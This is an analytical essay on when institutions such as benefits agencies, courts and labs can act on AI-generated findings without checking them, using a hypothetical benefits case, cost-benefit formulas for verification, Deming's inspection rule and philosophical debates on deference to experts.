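# When institutions should treat an AI system's conclusions as settled without checking

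## What it means for an institution to treat a conclusion as settled

Courts, public agencies and scientists act every day on conclusions that nobody involved has examined. A traffic court accepts a calibrated speed meter's reading as the car's speed. A biologist who matches a gene sequence against a reference database does not repeat the sequencing behind the entry. AI systems now produce similar-looking conclusions, such as that a person has undeclared income or that a scan shows a tumour, and an institution that receives them has to decide which ones its staff will use without re-examining them.

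A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 AI findings a year. For one finding, the system compared a claimant's declarations with bank records and reported, with 93% confidence, undeclared income of $400 a month since March. Software copies the amount and date into the claimant's file, which has no field for the confidence figure. In October a caseworker reads the file, cuts the benefit and calculates the overpayment since March. The claimant appeals, saying the $400 was a sister's share of the rent, which passed through the account on its way to the landlord. The appeal officer must decide whether the agency has to prove the income or the claimant has to disprove it.

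No one decided that the finding was true. The 93% was lost because a form had no box for it, and better forms would solve only part of the problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) notes that even where audit records document an AI system's uncertainty, the literature gives institutions little guidance on how that uncertainty should change their reviews or approvals.

The United States has had a rule for one version of this sequence since 1988. The Privacy Act, as published by GovInfo, forbids an agency to cut, suspend or finally deny a federal benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information and the claimant has had notice and time to contest the finding. The agency must verify the amount, the period, and whether the person had access to the money for their own use. An official who confirms only that $400 arrived each month has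 therefore not checked whether the claimant could use it, which is what the appeal depends on. A narrow exception allows a board of senior officials to waive verification if the data cover only identity and the amount of benefits another agency has paid, and if there is a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. Congress thus already allows agencies to act on some machine findings without checking them, though the claimant can still contest them.

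### The definition, and four things it is not

An institution treats a conclusion as settled when its staff base further decisions on it without re-examining it in the individual case. A check is any step that could reveal a wrong conclusion before someone acts on it. A caseworker who signs off a finding without access to the relevant bank record has not checked it, because nothing they can see could reveal a mistake. An appeal after benefits have been cut is a correction rather than a check, because the institution has already acted.

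Timing can be awkward here. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) traced a process at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in which a model scored new claims and a human reviewed the high scores, with payment paused in the meantime. For the purpose of pausing payment, the score was settled. For the purpose of the final decision it was still open. (In October 2026 the department answered a question, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), by stating that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. "Directly" leaves room for a model that sends claims to a reviewer first.)

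An institution can treat a false conclusion as settled. Suppose 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 findings are wrong. The error rate, the share of a system's conclusions in a stated kind of case that are wrong, is then 5%, and an agency that checks nothing acts on all 5,000 errors. A check that catches 4,000 of them has a detection rate of 80%. The other 1,000 go into the files, where nothing distinguishes them from the correct findings.

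An institution can treat a finding as settled whether or not its officials believe it. Belief, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case. Philosophers distinguish it from acceptance, which Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes as taking a proposition as a premise in practical reasoning and action. In Soter's example, a lawyer who thinks a client is guilty accepts the client's innocence for the length of the trial. Soter focuses mainly on people who accept what they do not believe. Institutional settling is broader, because the agency's rule binds caseworkers whether they agree with the finding or privately doubt it.

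Cohen, who did much to establish the distinction, holds that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. A caseworker can be 93% sure of the income, but the file either records it or doesn't. Cohen also argues that acceptance, unlike belief, extends to whatever a person sees to follow from what they have accepted. An agency that accepts the income figure therefore also accepts that it overpaid the claimant and that the claimant owes a debt. If a decision needs three findings, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, all three will be right in only about 86% of cases, and the final decision won't show this lower reliability. One remedy is to limit what an accepted finding may be used for. Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that a person can reasonably accept a proposition in one context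 and not in another. The agency might accept the $400 as a reason to write to the claimant but not as a reason to cut the benefit.

Admissibility is a much lower bar than settlement. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is generally admissible. The other side can still dispute its weight before the jury, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) points out that this may be harder with machine output, because nobody can cross-examine it. By contrast, when a court takes judicial notice of a fact, it accepts the fact without proof because it cannot reasonably be disputed, and in a civil case the judge must instruct the jury to take the fact as conclusive.

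Finally, treating a conclusion as settled is different from handing over the whole decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, counts as overreliance both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision that the system should not make. An institution can do either without the other. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates a system's output into evidence, a recommendation and a reported confidence, and treats all three as inputs to a decision that remains the organisation's. The agency could treat the system's conclusion about the $400 as settled and still leave its staff to decide whether the money counts under the rules, whether the claimant knew that it did, and what should happen next.

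Michigan's earlier MiDAS system did not separate these questions. According to an advocacy group cited in Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), it flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. It also averaged a person's income instead of looking at individual paychecks. Someone who earns $1,200 in January and nothing in February or March averages $400 a month, so if they honestly declare zero for February, they appear to have hidden $400. Averaging was a poor basis for finding a mismatch, and no calculation could justify the decision to treat a mismatch as fraud.

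### Grades of acceptance

Acceptance comes in grades, which differ in what has to happen before an error comes to light.

At the strictest level of checking, someone reviews every case, as a pharmacist reads each prescription before dispensing it. The benefits agency would have a caseworker open the underlying records for each of the 100,000 findings.

Under sampling, the institution accepts most conclusions and examines some. If the agency draws 1,000 of its 100,000 accepted findings at random and investigates them thoroughly, it can use this audit sample to estimate the error rate. The audit does not directly help claimants whose findings are among the other 99,000.

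An institution can also treat a conclusion as true until someone produces evidence against it, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption. In American federal civil cases, the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The burden of persuading the court stays with whoever had it at the start, so a claimant who brings the lease and the sister's bank transfers to rebut a presumption does not take on the burden of proving the whole case by doing so.

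MLB, the top North American baseball league, introduced such a rule in 2026. The umpire's call on a pitch stands unless the batter, pitcher or catcher disputes it, in which case a camera system decides. Umpires get roughly 94% of pitches right, by the estimate in CFJC Today's *Robot umpires approved for MLB in 2026 as part of challenge system*. Yet of 4,452 challenges counted in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, 53.3% succeeded, so players pick out bad calls far better than chance would. But each team starts a game with only two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails, and a bad call that nobody disputes stands. Success also varies with who is challenging. Catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, won 59.4% of their challenges, while pitchers won 34.8%. By comparison, a benefit claimant knows exactly where the money came from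 but often doesn't know which record the system read.

At the last grade, no one can challenge the conclusion. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling in 2025, and players cannot contest the system's calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Players could previously make three unsuccessful challenges a set, according to SPORTbible, so line calls have moved up a grade within a few years. *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts* reports that the electronic system still caused controversy several times at its first tournament.

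An institution can combine these grades. For example, an agency may let findings stand unless someone challenges them, and audit a sample of the unchallenged ones to catch mistakes that nobody disputed.

### Why institutions settle things, and what AI changes

The most obvious reason to treat a conclusion as settled is that checking takes staff time. If a caseworker needs half an hour to check one finding, 100,000 findings take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for thirty people. Delay also does harm, especially to claimants waiting for money. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, courts should avoid "unjustifiable expense and delay" as well as ascertain the truth. People also need to know when a decision is final so that they can spend the payment or sign the lease. Settling conclusions also helps with consistency, because two claimants with identical payroll records should get the same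 answer, and thirty caseworkers starting from scratch will not always give them the same one.

These are good reasons, but they favour whoever treats the conclusion as settled. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags problems in food-assistance cases, and that federal law will soon make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits. A state in that position gains from acting on flags, but the harm from a wrong flag falls on the family. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, finds that fraud-detection algorithms in several countries have led agencies to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

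None of these issues is unique to AI, and most of them came up decades ago with speed meters. The first change is volume. A speed meter produces one kind of number, but a language model can produce findings about income, household and intent from a single file, faster than any office can read them.

The reasoning behind those findings is also hard to inspect. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) argues that an institution needs a stable way to trace an outcome back to its basis, including who had authority and who approved what. If evidence is missing, staff can try to recover it, and if it is ambiguous, they can send it for review. If the institution cannot read the evidence, the paper advises blocking or narrowing the action. Fluent text can make it hard to tell which of these cases applies. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses a 2025 evaluation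 in which three legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those answers cited a real source for a proposition it did not support, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the source.

Those percentages apply only to the versions that the evaluators tested. A supplier can replace the model without changing the interface, leaving the agency to rely on test results from a different system. The figures may well have improved since, but that possibility is not enough for an institution to treat conclusions as settled.

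Finally, many institutions can use the same system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, found agencies piloting commercial products such as Lexis+ AI, which law firms also buy. When two institutions use the same model, they may agree because of correlated errors, mistakes that two systems or reviewers make on the same cases more often than expected by chance. The study also found register entries for other systems with no mention of uncertainty.

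### Three kinds of deference

A caseworker who accepts a finding without examining it is deferring to the system. Karnatak and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deference. Deference is uninformed when the caseworker accepts the output because that is easiest, for instance when eighty files are waiting and the "accept" button is already highlighted. It is informed when the system gives reliable signals that the caseworker can interpret, such as that the finding rests on an employer's payroll record and that findings of this type have held up when investigated. It is misinformed when the signals are misleading. If findings marked 93% are right only 70% of the time, a conscientious caseworker who weighs that number will trust the findings too much as a result.

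Karnatak and colleagues regard misinformed deference as especially damaging, and their account of the American case *Mata v. Avianca* supports this view. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned the citations, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Asking felt like a check but could hardly have revealed the error, since ChatGPT was its source.

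Experience does not reliably fix the problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the independent evidence justifies. Each satisfactory use makes people rely on the system a little more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this.

Karnatak and colleagues apply their test to a particular user and a particular output, and they require that the user be able to inspect and contest that output. Taken strictly, this would rule out many ordinary institutional practices, since an officer using a speed meter cannot inspect its circuits. It seems more reasonable to let the institution be informed on its staff's behalf, by having someone test the system properly, record where it is reliable, and tell caseworkers which findings they may use without checking. Findings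 must still be open to contest, however, because a right of appeal is little use to a claimant who cannot learn which record the finding came from.

To be informed in this sense, an institution needs to know three things about a class of findings. The first is the system's track record, meaning how often its past conclusions in a stated kind of case matched independently established truth. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that users are right to withhold deference from a system with a poor record or opaque training data, though philosophers dispute whether even an excellent record should lead people to replace their own judgement with the system's. The second is the validated domain, meaning the kinds of case, the population and the system version that record covers. Results for salaried employees do not carry over to people who share a bank account with a sister. The third is the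 time and work a check takes, which the agency has to weigh against the harm the check would prevent. Matching $400 to a payroll record may take five minutes, while finding out whose money it was could take a fortnight and require a lease and two phone calls.

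## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

Suppose the benefits agency buys a better system, which is wrong in 1% of its findings. A caseworker can check a finding in half an hour, at a cost of $25, but will catch only some of the errors. To decide whether to pay for these checks, the agency can compare the average cost per finding with and without them.

The expected cost of accepting a finding without a check is the error rate, p, multiplied by L, the loss a wrong finding causes. If p is 1% and L is $2,000, the expected cost is $20.

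With a check, the agency pays c, the cost of the check, on every finding. A check with detection rate d misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss from errors falls from p × L to p × (1 − d) × L. But the caseworker will also reject some findings that were correct. Say this happens to a share f of the correct findings and costs m each time, because someone has to reopen the case while the overpayment continues. That adds (1 − p) × f × m. The check is worth its cost when the loss it prevents is larger than these two costs together:

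p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × m

Suppose the caseworker catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct findings, and each wrong rejection costs $100. The check then prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $12 of loss per finding, which is less than its cost of about $27 ($25 for the check itself and $1.98 for wrong rejections). Over a year of 100,000 findings, caseworkers would catch 600 of the 1,000 errors and save $1.2 million, at a cost of $2.7 million. They would also reject 1,980 correct findings, so more than three-quarters of their rejections would be mistakes.

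With these figures, the check breaks even at an error rate of about 2.25%. The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. If a wrong finding costs $20,000, perhaps because the claimant falls behind on rent and loses their flat, the same $27 check prevents $120 of loss and pays for itself at any error rate above about 0.22%.

A check also has to be able to change what the agency does. If the rules require a pause in payment whatever the caseworker finds, checking before the pause prevents none of the harm the pause causes. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven AI models 324 simulated collaborations in which they could pay to test a partner's work. In one, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. In the scenarios where the best choice was to buy no test, the models bought 108 tests, 61 of which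 could not have lowered later costs. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios. So an agency could perhaps let an AI system decide which findings to check, but it would have to test that system's choices too.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Long before AI, factories had to decide whether to test incoming parts or send them straight to the production line. In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming divides the cost of testing one part by the cost of repairing a product that fails because of a bad part. The factory should test every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below. This is the agency's formula for a perfect check, one that catches every error and never rejects a good part.

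One television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought, although only about 1.5 in 10,000 were defective. Replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much as the test, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. The unnecessary tests made up almost 10% of the cost of making a set.

In Deming's banking example, reviewing a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The break-even error rate was one in 2,000, so Deming concluded that the bank should review everything. But Deming added that a reviewer may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the reviewer finds half, each review prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = 25 cents of loss, equal to its cost, so the example's safety margin came from assuming a perfect reviewer.

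The rule has other conditions. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four, including that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves and that a bad part always makes the product fail that test. A benefits agency has no equivalent test. A wrong finding does not stop a case from being processed, and a claimant who never appeals may bear the loss without anyone at the agency hearing of it.

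The rule is all-or-none because nothing distinguishes one part from the next, so if one is worth testing, they all are. Deming remarks that if each batch came labeled with its share of defects, the factory could decide batch by batch. Although batches of parts have no such label, AI findings often come with one in the form of a confidence score.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

Suppose the score picks out 5% of the agency's findings, and 12% of these are wrong. That group of 5,000 contains 600 of the 1,000 errors. Checking one of them prevents $144 of loss on average and costs about $27. The error rate among the other 95,000 is only about 0.4%, and checking one of those prevents about $5. The agency should therefore check the doubtful group and accept the rest, unless errors are very expensive:

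| Policy | Wrong findings acted on | Yearly cost if an error costs $2,000 | Yearly cost if an error costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,000 | $2.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Check the doubtful 5% | 640 | $1.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Check everything | 400 | $3.5 million | $10.7 million |

The agency can also drop a doubtful finding without checking it. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems that have a cheap, unreliable check, such as a confidence score, and an expensive one, such as a human expert. They prove that the best policy has two thresholds: reject everything that scores below the lower one, accept everything above the upper one, and send what lies between to the expensive check. They assume that the expensive check is always right. The same pattern appears with the agency's less reliable caseworkers, when an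 error costs $2,000:

| Confidence in the finding | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of checking | Expected cost of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $20 | $35 | $99 |
| 93% | $140 | $83 | $93 |
| 88% | $240 | $123 | $88 |

At 93% accuracy, the finding about the sister's rent should go to a caseworker. At 88%, the accuracy of the doubtful 5%, dropping the finding is even cheaper than checking it. But that result assumes that dropping a correct finding costs $100. If it costs more than about $140, checking is cheaper again, and an overpayment of $200 a month would exceed that within the first month.

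This depends on two properties of the score. It must be calibrated, so that findings marked 93% are right 93% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, accepting one costs $600 on average instead of $140. The score must also be sharp, meaning it is often close to 0% or 100%. A system that marks every finding 99% and is wrong 1% of the time is calibrated, but its scores don't help the agency choose which findings to check.

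Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of the policy on a language model that solved Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With a resource-intensive check on every proposed digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. With selective checks, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, a reduction of 46%. With the score alone, it solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the score was less decisive. Checks fell from 2.8 per problem to 2, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

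The method keeps sending a small random share of high-scoring answers to the expensive check, because otherwise nobody would learn that the upper threshold had become too lenient. It controls errors only on average, so an agency could meet its overall target even if most of its errors were in cases involving people who share a bank account.

### Why better AI can mean more errors

As a system improves, its error rate eventually drops below the break-even point, and an agency that follows the formula stops checking. At an error rate of 2.3%, the agency checks all 100,000 findings and acts on 920 wrong ones. At 2.2%, it checks none and acts on 2,200. The number of claimants who suffer from an error more than doubles, even though the system has improved slightly. The agency's total cost is still a little lower than if it had kept checking, because it no longer pays caseworkers to check.

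Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find similar jumps in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, which models a single worker choosing how often to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the result. A tiny change in the worker's skill can tip the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating all of it, with or without verification. The jumps are abrupt partly because the model assumes that the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a rising penalty for heavy delegation, the worker delegates part of the work and the transition becomes smoother.

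The worker's choice can also be bad for the institution. In the paper's main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the institution and 14 to the worker, who therefore has less reason to verify. A more capable AI system can then lower the quality of the work, because people who are poor at verification become more likely to delegate. But the AI in that example succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Where the system is more accurate than the person, delegating no longer lowers the success rate, and the remaining question is how many of the system's errors are worth the effort of catching.

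Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result. They calculate the verification cost by multiplying an expert's wage by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, then dividing by the expert's experience. When automation is cheaper than human labour but verification costs more than the firm is willing to pay, they place the task in the "Runaway Risk Zone". Competition then pushes firms to use the output unverified, especially if others bear the losses from failures.

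The agency's formula does not include the cost of producing a finding, so cheaper automation must affect the value of checking in other ways. One is by increasing the number of findings. Thirty caseworkers can check 100,000 findings a year, but if the system becomes cheap enough to produce a million, the agency needs 300 caseworkers or has to leave most findings unchecked. Expertise may also become scarcer, since AI takes over the routine work from which junior staff used to learn. And an agency may not bear the whole loss from an error. If an error costs $20,000 but $18,000 of that falls on the claimant, an agency that counts only its own $2,000 will decide that the check is not worth its cost. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability and insurance rules that make whoever deploys the system pay for more of the harm.

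The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much of the economy is in the risky zone. Its most useful warning for an institution is about the obvious shortcut of having a second AI system check the first. Suppose such a check costs ten cents to run, catches 20% of the errors because the two systems have similar blind spots, and wrongly rejects 2% of correct findings. It prevents $4 of loss per finding and costs about $2, mostly from the correct findings it rejects, so the agency should buy it. But 800 of the 1,000 errors remain, and if the file now describes every finding as "verified", staff will probably trust those 800 more than before. For critical work, Deming recommended a similar-looking check in which two people do the same calculation separately and a machine compares the results, which works because two people seldom make the same mistake.

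### What a check costs in different fields

A clerk can confirm in a minute that a cited court case exists, but reading the case to see whether it supports the argument may take half an hour. Only reading the case would catch the kind of unsupported citation the legal research tools produced.

A formal proof is cheaper to check, and the check is far more reliable. A proof assistant, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic, can often check a proof in seconds, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. If a run costs five cents and catches practically every faulty step, and a false theorem would cost $2,000, checking saves money on average at any error rate above 0.0025%. The institution should run the proof assistant every time, no matter how good the system that wrote the proof is.

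A second doctor can read a scan within minutes, but it may take a biopsy or months of follow-up to learn whose diagnosis was right. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. Judged against a panel of radiologists, the clinician alone was right about all 14 possible conditions in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. From this they infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's readings of 38 cases are limited evidence about radiology in general, but a detection rate that low would change the agency's decision. Even at a loss of $20,000 per error, its $27 check would prevent only $18 of loss.

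No one can fully check a forecast before the date it refers to. A reviewer can go over the data and the arithmetic, but a forecast with sound inputs may still be wrong. This matters little for tomorrow's weather, because the answer arrives in a day and a track record builds up quickly. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which shows up in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to fail. In the meantime, people may mistake a system's good quarterly figures and persuasive reports for success.

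The agency may never learn whether a judgement of character, such as a finding that a claimant is dishonest, was correct. A second reviewer can disagree with the finding but may be unable to show that it is wrong, so neither the error rate nor the detection rate has a clear value. The agency can still ask the system for narrower findings that someone can check, such as whether the claimant received the letter asking about other accounts and what they wrote in reply, and leave the question of honesty to its staff.

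If the agency uses the formula alone, it gets a perverse answer for forecasts and judgements of character. The more a check costs, the stronger the case for skipping it, so the agency would add a conclusion that nobody can check to the file, even though the expense of a check is no evidence that the conclusion is right. The agency also has to compare accepting the conclusion with dropping it. If accepting a wrong finding loses $2,000 and dropping a correct one loses $100, accepting is cheaper only if fewer than about 4.8% of such findings are wrong. Without a track record, the agency has no grounds for believing the error rate is that low.

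### Where the formula can mislead

The error rate is the number the agency is least likely to know. Deming warns that a factory should stop inspecting only if past results show that even its worst deliveries have defect rates below the break-even rate. If quality swings unpredictably, Deming suggests a rule by Joyce Orsini, which applies when a defect costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as a test. The factory tests 200 items from each batch, and if it finds any defect, it tests the rest. The agency's ratio is 80, so the rule would apply. But if the true error rate were 1%, about 87% of samples would contain an error, and the agency would check most batches in full when checking none would have been cheaper.

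Finding out the error rate can therefore be worth a lot. Suppose the agency thinks rates of 0.5% and 4% are equally likely. The average is 2.25%, so checking everything and checking nothing cost about the same. If the agency knew the rate was 4%, it would check everything and save about $2.1 million a year compared with checking nothing. If it knew the rate was 0.5%, it would check nothing. On average, knowing the rate in advance is worth about $1 million a year, which would pay for a very thorough audit. Deming likewise prefers to inspect everything when quality is close to the break-even point, because that gathers information fastest.

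The error rate can also rise when neither the system nor the check has changed. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows how this can happen in automated research. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 results, of which 1,000 are new and true, and the checker accepts all of these along with 1% of the 9,000 false ones. About 8% of the accepted results are false. Once the easy discoveries have run out, only 50 of 10,000 proposals are new and true. The same checker then accepts 50 true results and about 100 false ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted results are false. Unless false proposals also become rarer, the checker has to keep improving to maintain the same quality. A benefits agency could see the same effect if claimants became more careful about declaring income, because false alarms would then make up a larger share of its findings.

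Some losses have no obvious price. Deming writes that repairs are only a small part of what a defect costs once it reaches a customer, and that the business lost through dissatisfied customers may be enormous and is impossible to estimate. It is no easier to put a figure on a false accusation of fraud. But the agency can turn the question around. At an error rate of 1%, its check pays if a wrong finding costs more than about $4,500. Officials who could never agree on the price of an eviction may easily agree that it is worse than losing $4,500. (American courts weigh similar considerations when they decide what procedure an agency owes a claimant, without requiring a sum.)

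Rare disasters are a harder problem, because they can make up most of the average loss and still be missing from the agency's data. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong findings cost $2,000 and the hundredth costs $2 million, perhaps because other institutions copy an accusation of fraud and a family loses its home, its income and custody of a child. The average loss is then about $22,000, and the agency should check everything. But only one finding in 10,000 leads to a disaster. If the agency audits 1,000 findings, there is a 90% chance that the sample will include no disasters and the agency will conclude that errors cost $2,000 and stop checking.

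Many errors may also be in the same direction. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow's home-buying business, where a pricing model systematically overvalued houses as the market shifted, so buying more houses added to the loss instead of averaging it out. They propose limiting unverified work according to how much harm an institution is prepared to risk. If the benefits agency will tolerate one disaster a year, it can accept at most 10,000 findings unchecked. Checking all 100,000 with a check that catches 60% of errors would still let through four disasters a year. To stay within its limit, the agency would have to use fewer findings or find a check that catches nine out of ten of the errors that lead to disaster.

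## Whether a less accurate reviewer can improve on the system

A check that catches nine out of ten errors is hard to find when the available reviewers make more mistakes than the system does. Suppose the benefits agency's system reports undeclared income in 100,000 cases and is right in 95% of them. A caseworker who reads the same files and judges whether each claimant had undeclared income is right 80% of the time. Philosophers have long debated the general question of what people should do with their own opinion when they know that someone else is right more often.

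### The argument for complete deference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people should set their own opinion aside when an authority is more reliable than they are. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls his reasoning the track-record argument. A caseworker might first make up their own mind and then give the system's answer extra weight because it is usually right. They do as well as the system in cases where the extra weight leads them to adopt its answer, but no better than before in cases where they keep their own. Mixing the two opinions therefore gives a worse result than following the system every time.

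Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from what people should do to what they should believe. On this view, an authority's belief supplies a preemptive reason, which replaces a person's other reasons instead of adding to them. A driver who stops at a red light still knows she is late for work, but she does not weigh that against the light. Zagzebski also points to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by predicting green in about three-quarters of trials, and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

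An agency that accepted this argument would follow the system and spare itself the cost of the caseworker.

### What a disagreement is worth

Assume for now that the system and the caseworker make their mistakes independently. Both are right in 76,000 cases and both are wrong in 1,000. Only the system is right in 19,000, and only the caseworker in 4,000. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in 83% of those. If the institution always follows the caseworker, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. If it follows the caseworker in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy falls to 87.5%, so Raz's argument holds so far.

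But the agency can use the caseworker's disagreements to choose which cases to check thoroughly, without letting the caseworker overrule the system. The system's finding is wrong only 1.3% of the time when the caseworker agrees with it, compared with 17% when the caseworker disagrees. For the 23,000 disputed cases, someone can ask for the lease and phone the landlord. If that check always finds the truth, it removes four-fifths of the system's errors, leaving 1,000 errors and a final error rate of 1%.

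Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that the track-record argument fails for beliefs because people can suspend judgement. Raz's example, a decision whether to sell some shares, has no such third option, since doing nothing amounts to not selling. People who suspend judgement in some of the cases where they disagree with the expert can make fewer mistakes than the expert does.

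Keren adds that Raz's argument needs an assumption about costs, for instance that a mistake is equally bad in either direction. At the agency it isn't. With the earlier prices, acting on a wrong finding costs $2,000 and dropping a correct one costs $100. Accepting a disputed finding then costs about $348 on average, and dropping it costs $83. So even if no thorough check is available, the agency should let the caseworker's objection stop the finding. Over a year this avoids $8 million of loss from errors. It costs $1.9 million in correct findings dropped and $2.5 million in caseworkers' time, which leaves a saving of $3.6 million, although the agency now reaches the right answer in 80% of cases instead of 95%. (The saving disappears if dropping a correct finding costs more than about $290.)

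These results depend heavily on the assumption that the caseworker's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the caseworker is still right 80% of the time overall but errs on 60% of the system's mistakes, perhaps because the sister's rent looks like income to anyone who reads only the bank statement. Then 3,000 errors pass with the caseworker's agreement, and the final error rate is 3% even with a perfect check of every dispute. The thorough check also becomes less productive, finding 2,000 errors in 19,000 disputes, or one for every nine to ten files, compared with one for about every six before.

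A system that is more accurate than its reviewer may still be too unreliable to settle a question. In Keren's example, an ignorant student, Al, knows that a fellow student, Sue, is slightly less likely than he is to be wrong about something, but still very likely to be wrong. This does not justify Al in believing what Sue says. Similarly, a system that is right 60% of the time may be more accurate than every caseworker at an agency, but the agency should still refuse to cut anyone's benefit based only on the system's conclusion.

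### When the reviewer knows about a broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, and an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula because it has no variable for broken legs.

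The agency can calculate how strong such a fact has to be. Before the caseworker objects, the odds that a finding is right are 19 to 1. This caseworker is four times as likely to object to a wrong finding as to a correct one (80% against 20%), so an objection cuts the odds to 4.75 to 1, which is the 83% above. To make the finding more likely wrong than right, the caseworker needs evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up if the finding is wrong as if it is right. A lease in the sister's name, together with matching monthly transfers to the landlord, is probably strong enough, but a general feeling that the claimant is honest is much too weak.

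This way of reasoning belongs to the total-evidence view, on which an expert's opinion is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows. Lackey defends this view with several replies to the track-record argument. One is that if the expert's word is strong enough to outweigh a person's other reasons in every ordinary case, that person will be right exactly as often as someone who defers blindly. Lackey also thinks a person who follows the expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful will make fewer mistakes than one who always defers.

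Zagzebski accepts that an authority can say something too outrageous to believe, such as a doctor telling a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She replies that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the instruction as outrageous only by comparing it with other things they know, so they are still weighing evidence.

Another objection is that experts don't know everything. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and refused to say why, so Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons for flying higher. A caseworker is in the same position if the system reports only its conclusion. If the file lists the records the system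 read, the caseworker can see that the lease was not among them.

Evidence can also support the expert. Jäger reports Dormandy's argument that an authority's word plus an independent reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has often considered that reason already, so adding it would count it twice. Jäger doubts that this objection works in general. At the agency, though, a caseworker adds little by rereading the bank statement and agreeing with the system, but a good deal by finding the same income in an employer's payroll record.

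Lackey also describes two practical problems with complete deference. First, people who rely on an authority have no reason to collect their own evidence, so they have little to fall back on if they lose confidence in it. An agency that stops asking for leases because the system doesn't need them couldn't redo its old cases if it found a fault in the system. Second, people who defer may be unable to explain the conclusion. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer on the word of a competent colleague, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist cannot answer questions about it. Similarly, a caseworker who knows only that the system found undeclared income cannot tell the claimant which payment caused the problem.

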